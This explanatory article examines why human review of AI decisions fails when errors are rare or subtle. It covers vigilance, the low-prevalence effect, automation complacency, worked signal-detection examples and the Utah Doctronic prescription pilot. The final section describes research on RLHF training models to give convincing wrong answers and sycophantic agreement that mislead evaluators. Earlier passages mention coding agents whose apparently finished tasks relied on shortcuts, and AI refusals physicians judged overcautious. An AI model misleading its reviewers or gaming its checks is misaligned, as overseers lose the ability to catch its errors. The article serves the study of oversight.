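# Why human review of AI decisions is hard when errors are rare, subtle and fast

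## What is a human reviewer of AI decisions expected to do?

A human reviewer is expected to check an AI system's decisions and change or stop the wrong ones. Banks use AI to assess loan applications, employers use it to sort job candidates and welfare agencies use it to decide who qualifies for benefits, and many of them keep a reviewer as a safeguard. Researchers more often use the broader term "human oversight". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who approves everything does not provide effective oversight.

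Catching errors is only one of a reviewer's jobs, but it is probably the one most people have in mind. It gets harder as the AI improves. The remaining errors are rare, can look much like correct decisions, and may take effect before anyone has read them.

### Approval, supervision and audit

A reviewer can check a decision before it takes effect, while the system is carrying it out, or afterwards.

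Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when an AI's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. Utah has been using this arrangement for repeat prescriptions. An AI system from the company Doctronic asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

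With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI announced in 2025, works largely this way. The user sets a goal, the software navigates websites and connected services to reach it, and the user can interrupt, take over the browser or stop the task. The agent also asks permission before consequential actions, so it combines supervision with approval. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

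Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that relies on audit. The team tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot. It reviews the outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. Some tasks that looked complete turned out to rely on a shortcut or on misaligned data.

The Utah pilot is due to move from approval to audit as its record grows. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every prescription renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients and after it is issued for the next 1,000. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot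 was still in the approval stage seven months after the partnership began.

A physician who spots a bad renewal before it is issued prevents it, while one who spots it a week later can only limit the damage. If the monthly sample is random, even a perfect reviewer who reads a tenth of the renewals will find only about a tenth of the wrong ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce declined. Its stated reason was that a licensed physician reviews every refill decision, which in its view ensured that the program was already operating safely. Most people would find that reassuring. The argument for caution runs as follows:

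1. Automation takes over the easy cases, and developers remove the obvious errors.
2. The errors that remain are rare, hard to see and quick to take effect.
3. People are poor at finding errors of that kind.
4. So the presence of a reviewer does not show that anyone is catching the errors.

Its best-known source is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about control rooms in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony more pointedly as a solution that makes the problem larger.

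Bainbridge described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them from the system. But designers cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand loses practice and stops keeping track of the plant's state. When something goes wrong, that operator has to act quickly on very little information, in a situation that calls for more skill than usual.

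Bainbridge thought it was nearly impossible for a person to watch reliably for rare faults. She concluded from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but she doubted this would work because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because it compensates for each small deviation until it no longer can.

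Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can specify the decisions fully, the computer will weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the operator should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in training operators.

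Her paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, and its strongest wording ("humanly impossible") rests on studies of people watching displays. A human on the loop is in a similar position, but a reviewer who opens one insurance claim after another has something to do every minute, so the half-hour limit may not apply in the same form. Her point about checking decisions carries over better to AI, and may even be stronger now, because the computers she wrote about followed rules that an engineer had written down. A system that has learned from data often has no such rules to check against, so the reviewer can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

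The premise most open to dispute is that the remaining errors are hard to see. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, supports it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), writing that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users may not notice. Yet AI systems also make glaring mistakes, and Bainbridge herself granted that a catastrophic breakdown is relatively easy to identify. People can still miss glaring mistakes if they aren't watching. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent. They base this judgement on fieldwork and earlier research,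 not on a measured effect.

A particular reviewer may still catch nearly every error, but no one can know this just from the reviewer's presence. Finding out requires measuring how often the reviewer catches errors.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

The usual tool for analysing the reviewer's task is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to reviewers who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Objecting to a wrong decision is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and objecting to a correct decision is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer objects to.

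Two different things lie behind these rates. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling a decision wrong. A reviewer with a low criterion objects readily, and so collects many hits and many false alarms; raising the criterion reduces both. The hit rate alone therefore says little about skill, since anyone can reach 100% by objecting to everything. To separate skill from readiness to object, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula

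d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who flags right and wrong decisions equally often has a d′ of zero.

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. An insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 20 of them wrong. The prevalence of errors, *p*, is 0.2%. If a reviewer checks every claim with hit rate *h*, the share of all decisions that are wrong and still get through is

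*p*(1 − *h*).

With a hit rate of 80%, the share of claims with an error that gets through is 0.002 × 0.2, or 0.04%, which is four claims a day. With a hit rate of zero, all 20 errors get through. The formula also shows how a better AI can fail to make the result safer. Suppose the developers halve the error rate to 0.1%, but the reviewer, who now meets fewer errors, catches 60% of them instead of 80%. Four errors a day still get through.

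The formula leaves out false alarms, which take up most of the reviewer's day when errors are this rare. The table compares three reviewers at the same insurer, with counts rounded to whole claims.

| Reviewer | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 499 |
| Same sensitivity, higher criterion | 2.5 | 56% | 1% | 11 | 100 |
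| Same false-alarm rate, subtler errors | 1.5 | 44% | 5% | 9 | 499 |

Even the reviewer who catches 16 errors is wrong in about 97 of every 100 objections, and so might understandably start to object less often.

Rarity works mainly on the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a formula for the best place to set it. In simplified form, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least

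(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. For the insurer, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 499. If a miss costs no more than a false alarm, the bar is so high that a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 should, under the usual assumption of normal distributions, catch only about two of the 20 errors. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the bar drops to about five, and the same reviewer should catch 14 or 15 while flagging some 290 correct claims. So a reviewer who grows reluctant to object when errors are rare is not necessarily careless. Whether the reluctance goes too far depends on what a miss costs, which the insurer may never have told the reviewer. Psychologists call the rise in misses when targets become rare the low-prevalence effect.

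When errors are subtle, wrong decisions look much like right ones, so the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) falls. The reviewer can then maintain the hit rate only by raising more false alarms. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output despite evidence against it, can cause the reviewer to miss even more errors.

When decisions come fast, a reviewer has less time to gather evidence. One person reading all 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day would have 2.9 seconds for each. This lack of time also shows up in the data as low sensitivity, but the remedy is different, because a reviewer who had ten minutes might easily see the error.

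An ordinary work log can't show any of these quantities, because it records a missed error the same way as a correct approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. Overall, at least one physician found the recommended renewal appropriate 97% of the time, so the second physician sided with the AI in about six of every nine disputed cases. The first physician may have raised false alarms in those six, or the second may have missed something. The 91% may also include missed errors, so the agreement rate is not a hit rate. Utah has since begun an independent review.

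### Accountability, appeal and learning

Organisations also employ reviewers for reasons that do not depend on catching a large share of errors. One is accountability, because a named, licensed person answers for the decision. The EDPS cautions against using that person to deflect responsibility for what the system does. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

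A human reviewer may also handle appeals. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point in the renewal process, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. Because the patient or pharmacist spots the problem, the physician has to judge one disputed case well rather than find it among thousands. This works only for errors that someone outside the system notices.

Developers and regulators also use review to learn how a system behaves. In the Utah pilot, physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had also analysed its system's disagreements with the physicians by about the third month, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".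 A reviewer who catches only half the errors in a sample can still discover an unanticipated kind of failure, but will report about half the true error rate. A regulator who treats that figure as accurate may relax the checks too soon.

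## Why do people miss errors that are rare?

A reviewer may miss a rare error after watching for too long (the vigilance decrement), after learning to expect that the next decision will be fine (the low-prevalence effect), or while busy with other work (automation complacency). Psychologists study these as separate problems. They are easy to confuse because each leads to missed errors, but they need different remedies. For example, a break may refresh someone who has stared at a screen for an hour, but it won't change their well-founded belief that 998 of every 1,000 claims are correct.

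### Time spent watching

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols sometimes missed echoes, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could usefully watch a screen. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a simple stand-in for the radar display and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. These double jumps made up fewer than 1% of the pointer's movements. Participants watched for two hours. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second, and the miss rate stayed near that level until the end.

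The double jumps were equally rare in every half-hour, so their rarity cannot explain the decline, but time on watch can. Most of the decline came early. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research of this kind.

A double jump is over in a moment and leaves no trace, so a watcher whose attention lapses for that moment misses it for good. Someone supervising an AI agent whose actions scroll past faces much the same problem. Reviewing insurance claims one by one is different, because each claim stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where people look for signals that come and go, and screening work, where an expert studies an image until ready to move on. The claims reviewer would be fairly safe if lapses of attention were the only problem.

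### Expecting nothing to be wrong

Wolfe and his colleagues Horowitz and Kenner had already shown that people miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), untrained participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, which were ambiguous in the same way as X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did, though the tools were no harder to see. False alarms fell as misses rose, as one would expect if people had raised their criterion.

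Wolfe and another colleague, Van Wert, later argued that people adjust two thresholds when targets become rare: the criterion for answering "yes" and how long they search before answering "no". A claims reviewer might likewise object only to more obvious discrepancies and stop reading sooner.

Giving up the search too early seems to be an important reason people miss rare errors. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of displays. Students who spent longer on the displays without a T tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

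The same students took a 15-minute vigilance test, in which letters appeared one at a time and they pressed a button whenever an X followed an A. Students who held up well on this test were only slightly better at finding the rare Ts, which suggests that missing rare targets is not just a matter of fading attention. The correlation was 0.29, so vigilance accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation may be low partly because Peltier and Becker scored vigilance as the change between the first and last quarters of a short test, and such scores are noisy. Still, how well a student searched when half the displays contained a T predicted accuracy on rare Ts much better, with a correlation of 0.67.

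Some researchers suspected a simpler cause. After pressing "no" hundreds of times, a person may press it again out of habit, even after seeing the target. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. If that had held up, adding an "undo" button to a review screen would have been an easy fix. But Peltier and Becker point out that other researchers could not reproduce the result, and neither could they in an earlier study.

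The best summary of this research is a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance on a search task when 40–60% of the displays contained a target with performance when 1–30% did. The meta-analysis measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two conditions in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a *g* of 0.8 large.

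The average for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative value means that people demanded more evidence before saying they had found a target when targets were rare. The average for sensitivity was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so there was no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from non-targets.

Expertise made no reliable difference to the shift in criterion. Radiologists and airport security officers shifted theirs much as novices did. A time limit on the task made no reliable difference either. The shift was larger when prevalence fell further.

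The figure of −1.80 probably overstates the shift. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and researchers don't submit weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding. However, they could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. They also estimate that the shift in a new study could fall anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10, and the weak end is close to no effect. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size in any particular workplace is uncertain.

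Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of displays, and few went below 1%. The insurer in the earlier example has errors in 0.2% of its claims. A baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items is one of the few sources of evidence for rates that low. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time on 92% of occasions, but spotted those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time on only 27% of occasions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

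The players were responding to how often each kind of item appeared, not only to how often they saw illegal items overall. If the same is true of reviewers, someone who reliably catches a common kind of AI error may still miss a kind that occurs once a year. Lack of practice could explain some of this, though, because a player who has seen an item only twice may not know what it looks like.

### Missed cancers in a working clinic

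Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether these laboratory findings hold in ordinary clinical work, where mistakes have consequences. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

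The radiologists missed 15 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% of the same set of cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, since the laboratory session lasted about three hours and the readers still missed fewer cancers.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient would have to come back for a needless test. This may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

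The false-alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the hit rates, they give a d′ of about 1.4 for the clinic and 1.8 for the laboratory. So the radiologists may have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, as well as less willing to report it. This is tentative because there were only 50 cancers, but it suggests that a higher criterion may not explain the whole gap.

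### Attention on other work

In automation complacency, the reviewer looks somewhere else, usually because other work needs doing and the system has been working well. This can happen early in a session, even to a reviewer who needs little evidence to flag an error.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of it. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the instruments for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between more and less reliable periods for others. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

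Parasuraman and his colleagues also ran the test with monitoring as the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and participants in the first version missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel.

"Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, because a person with three tasks has to divide their attention, and it is reasonable to give less to the one that seems to need little supervision. But a system that fails once a month seems to need little supervision until it fails.

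Later experiments made failures even rarer. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave participants a single automation failure in a half-hour session, and fewer people noticed it when it came late than when it came early. This looks like a vigilance decrement on top of complacency. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Realistic levels of system reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which was also worse when it was more mentally demanding and as they gained experience with the system.

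Participants trusted the system more as its reliability rose, and monitored it less well. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that apparently reports the same two studies, people who expressed more trust in automation and used it more often were worse monitors overall. This correlation doesn't establish that trust causes poor monitoring, because a reliable system gives people both good reason to trust it and few failures to practise detecting. Detection rates from a test with a single failure are also rough, because each participant either notices the failure or misses it.

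This problem clearly affects a physician who approves prescription renewals between appointments. It can also affect a claims reviewer with no other duties, because flagged claims create extra work. If the reviewer has to write a note on each flagged claim and answer questions about it, hundreds of false alarms a day amount to a second job, which leaves less attention for the claims they haven't read yet.

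An organisation could test which of these problems it has. If its reviewers miss more errors in the fourth hour than in the first, time on watch is a likely cause. If they miss as many in the first hour as in the fourth, but catch a far larger share in a batch where errors are common, the better explanation is that they rarely expect errors in their usual work. If the misses mostly disappear when someone else answers the phone, the reviewers had too much other work. These tests need errors the organisation already knows about, such as seeded errors.

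### When it makes sense to miss errors

Evans and colleagues think the low-prevalence effect is probably adaptive in most natural settings, even though it sounds like a defect in human judgement. Someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer, for example, is usually wrong. The insurer's claims show why a sensible reviewer might behave this way and why the insurer might still regret it.

Suppose a very good reviewer catches 90% of the 20 errors in the insurer's 10,000 daily claims and flags 5% of the correct claims. This reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.93 and flags about 517 claims a day, of which 18, or one in 29, are really wrong. After a few weeks, the reviewer starts to object only when the evidence is strong, and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.2%. Because the reviewer's sensitivity has not changed, the hit rate also falls, to about 52%.

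The table shows an average day before and after. The last column is based on assumed costs to the insurer of $6,000 per uncaught error and $20 per needless second look.

| | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right | Daily cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | about $22,000 |
| After | 10.4 | 20 | 34% | about $58,000 |

The reviewer seems much better to anyone who looks only at the flags. A third of them are now right, colleagues waste less time and customers wait less. But the work log doesn't show the eight or so additional errors that get through each day.

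The best criterion depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. We can use the earlier formula to work backwards from a reviewer's behaviour to the ratio that would justify it. Before the change, the reviewer acted as if a miss were about 290 times as bad as a false alarm, close to the insurer's true ratio of 300. Afterwards, the reviewer acted as if a miss were only about eight times as bad.

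That may accurately describe the reviewer's own position. The reviewer hears about every false alarm, through a reopened claim or an irritated colleague, but hears about a miss only if somebody discovers the error and traces it back to them. Suppose the insurer penalises a traced miss 300 times as heavily as a false alarm, but traces only one miss in 40. An average miss is then 7.5 times as bad for the reviewer as a false alarm, and the reviewer's best criterion is almost exactly the one in the second row. Choosing it is sensible given those incentives, but it costs the insurer about $36,000 a day. Accounting for the effort of reading carefully, which this example leaves out, would probably make the result worse.

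So telling reviewers to be more careful may not help much. The insurer has to change either how often reviewers expect errors or the consequences they face for missing one.

If the AI's error rate halves to 0.1% and the reviewer's costs stay the same, the formula requires evidence twice as strong, and the hit rate falls from about 51% to 42%. About six errors a day get through, down from almost ten. The result is still safer, but the reviewer's greater caution cancels some of the gain. The hit rate could fall far enough to cancel all of it, but that would be a steeper drop than this calculation predicts for such a skilled reviewer.

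By the same calculation, given their hit and false-alarm rates in the clinic and a prevalence of about 1%, the radiologists acted as if missing a cancer were roughly 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. In the laboratory, the figure was less than two. They raised their criterion in the clinic, but far less than the change in prevalence alone would have justified. They still missed 30% of the cancers, because many were hard to tell from healthy tissue and a lower criterion would have meant recalling more healthy women.

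### Reviewers who never learn the answer

The strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to AI review is that participants in many of the experiments learned whether they were right after every answer. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback enlarged the criterion shift by about 0.97 standard deviations compared with no feedback, although the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). They warn that laboratory studies with continuous feedback may overestimate the effect in workplaces that have little. Wolfe notes that experts in clinics and airports get partial feedback at best.

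Feedback could have this effect by teaching people how rare targets are. When targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that "no" was the correct answer, so people need more convincing before they answer "yes". Feedback at the end of a block of trials showed no such effect, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

Without feedback, people may instead raise more false alarms when errors are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 106 people search for a T among Ls with feedback after each trial. They missed more targets when 20% of the displays contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people, who did the same task without feedback, missed no more targets when targets were rare but raised more false alarms. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, in which people stretch a category to include more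 things as examples of it become scarce. A reviewer affected this way would object to more of an AI's correct decisions as the AI improved.

If that were the usual result, the main harm from rare errors would be wasted time, and this part of the case against human review would be different. But Cox's experiment may be a poor guide to very rare errors, because its 20% prevalence is 100 times the insurer's error rate. And in several other tasks without feedback, including spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the criterion no longer rose, but people did not reliably become readier to object.

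The radiologists in Evans's study weren't told when they missed a cancer, but they still missed far more in the clinic. They had years of experience and knew that cancer is rare in screening. Caruso and colleagues think that feedback works largely by shaping what people expect, and people can form expectations in other ways. For example, a reviewer can learn that errors are rare from an employer's announcement that the AI is 99.8% accurate, without getting feedback on 10,000 claims.

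Many reviewers of AI decisions also get lopsided feedback. A colleague may overrule them when they object, as second physicians did in about two-thirds of disputed renewals in Utah, but they usually hear nothing when they wrongly approve. Experiments with misleading feedback suggest that this imbalance matters. In one, researchers told participants that they had missed targets which did not exist, and the participants became readier to report a target. In another, on mammograms, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual effect. Feedback that mentions only false alarms would plausibly lead reviewers to approve more, though these experiments did not test that.

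### From pictures to decisions

The other big gap is in the tasks studied. The 29 publications in the meta-analysis used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes or letters. None had people check a written decision, such as a refused loan or a summary of a patient's notes. Evans's radiologists had marks from computer-aided detection software on their images, but they were reading the mammograms themselves, not checking the software's decisions.

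Checking faces against identity documents is closer to reviewing AI decisions than visual search is, because the person judges whether a claim is true, namely that the face and the photograph belong to the same person. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants wrongly accepted more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, and were comparatively confident when they did so. Feedback made this effect larger. An earlier face-matching study found the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback, so this task raises the same doubt about feedback as visual search. The confidence is also a worry, because an organisation might hope that its reviewers would know when to ask for a second opinion.

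Reading a decision differs from either task in ways that could affect how many errors people miss. A search ends when the person has looked everywhere, whereas a reviewer can always check one more figure in a loan file, which leaves more room to stop early. But some written errors, like a payment ten times the size of the claim, are obvious to anyone who reads the line, and a reviewer using any plausible criterion would object to them. Reviewers of text who know that errors are rare have the same incentive to object less as people searching pictures, but the search experiments cannot settle how much less they object.

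## Why are the remaining errors hard to see?

If an AI system calculates an insurance payment correctly but uses last year's policy, the error is hard to spot because all the figures on the screen agree with each other. Reviewers can miss many errors of this kind even when they are common.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They rejected 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40% of those in which it overlooked something. About a quarter of the ratings contained an error, so rarity probably doesn't explain the misses.

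### Developers remove the obvious errors first

Before a company releases an AI system, its developers test it, fix the failures they notice and add filters that block impossible outputs. This tends to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, so a reviewer who works as well as before can still catch a smaller share of them.

Suppose the insurer's AI at first gets 100 claims a day wrong, 80 of them in obvious ways and 20 in subtle ways. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The developers then add a filter that removes 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

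| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Hit rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 80 | 20 | 78 | 78% | 22 |
| After the filter | 4 | 16 | 8.4 | 42% | 11.6 |

Although the filter removes four-fifths of the errors, the number that get past the reviewer falls by only about half. The insurer is still better off, but a manager who assumes that the hit rate measured before the filter still holds will expect four or five errors a day to get through, when the actual number is nearly 12.

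The example assumes that the same errors are easy for both the filter and the reviewer to catch, which may not be true. Software that compares every payment with the policy database might catch errors that no person would spot but miss the bizarre ones. If the filter removed 95% of the subtle errors and 20% of the obvious ones, the reviewer's hit rate would rise to about 89%. So whether the remaining errors are subtle depends on how the developers looked for errors.

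The remaining errors in language models seem to have become harder to see, at least in the early years. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Early models often avoided a question, which is easy to notice. Larger models tuned with human feedback were much more likely to give a sensible-looking wrong answer, and people checking answers to difficult questions frequently overlooked the errors. Even on easy questions, the models made some mistakes that people missed. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so the study is better evidence for the kind of error that remains than for how often it occurs.

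Programmers describe a similar problem. *Stack Overflow Survey* (ADTmag, 2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 66% said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. The survey can cover only the near misses that developers noticed.

### Training can reward answers that look right

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters cannot always tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training may reward convincing errors. A reviewer with the same weaknesses as the raters would then face errors that training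 had, in effect, selected for being hard for them to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of the reading task, and from 30% to 48% in the programming task.

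The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests. But the wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed most of the benchmark's own tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more persuasively, and it was less likely to start out defending one answer and end up defending the other.

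The experiment became a standard reference for this danger, but its training procedure had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was not given the passage, so it could only score how good an argument sounded. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Accuracy had stayed near 50% during the original training, but it rose from 49% to 72% with full passages, a newer model and some other changes.

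Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Members of the original team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that the missing passage was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The miss rates are still good evidence that people struggle to spot wrong answers of this kind. It is much less certain that ordinary training produces such answers, or does so this often.

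Later work gives a condition for when it will. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied models that agree with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any unwanted trait in an answer. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that have the trait before training. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes that share by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*.

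Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait, and *Z* is the average weight of all answers. Training gives each answer a weight of e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours high rewards. The trait becomes more common if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀ and rarer if *m*₁ is smaller.

For example, suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets a reward of 1, every answer that corrects it gets 0, and *β* is 1. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterwards. One that agreed 2% of the time will agree about 5% of the time, because there were few such answers to amplify.

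The theorem helps reconcile the two sets of results on the reading task. A reward model may well score a persuasive wrong answer above a clumsy right one if it has no access to the passage, but access gives it a way to score the right one higher. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards commonly favoured agreement for some of the prompts, and that the direction of this tilt predicted how the model's behaviour changed.

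People's preferences between AI answers seem only loosely tied to correctness. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined people's choices between two AI answers to questions with a definite answer, and found that they picked the correct one only 74% of the time, though some of the rest may have been ties. When both answers were correct, people still preferred one 56% of the time, so they were also responding to something other than correctness.

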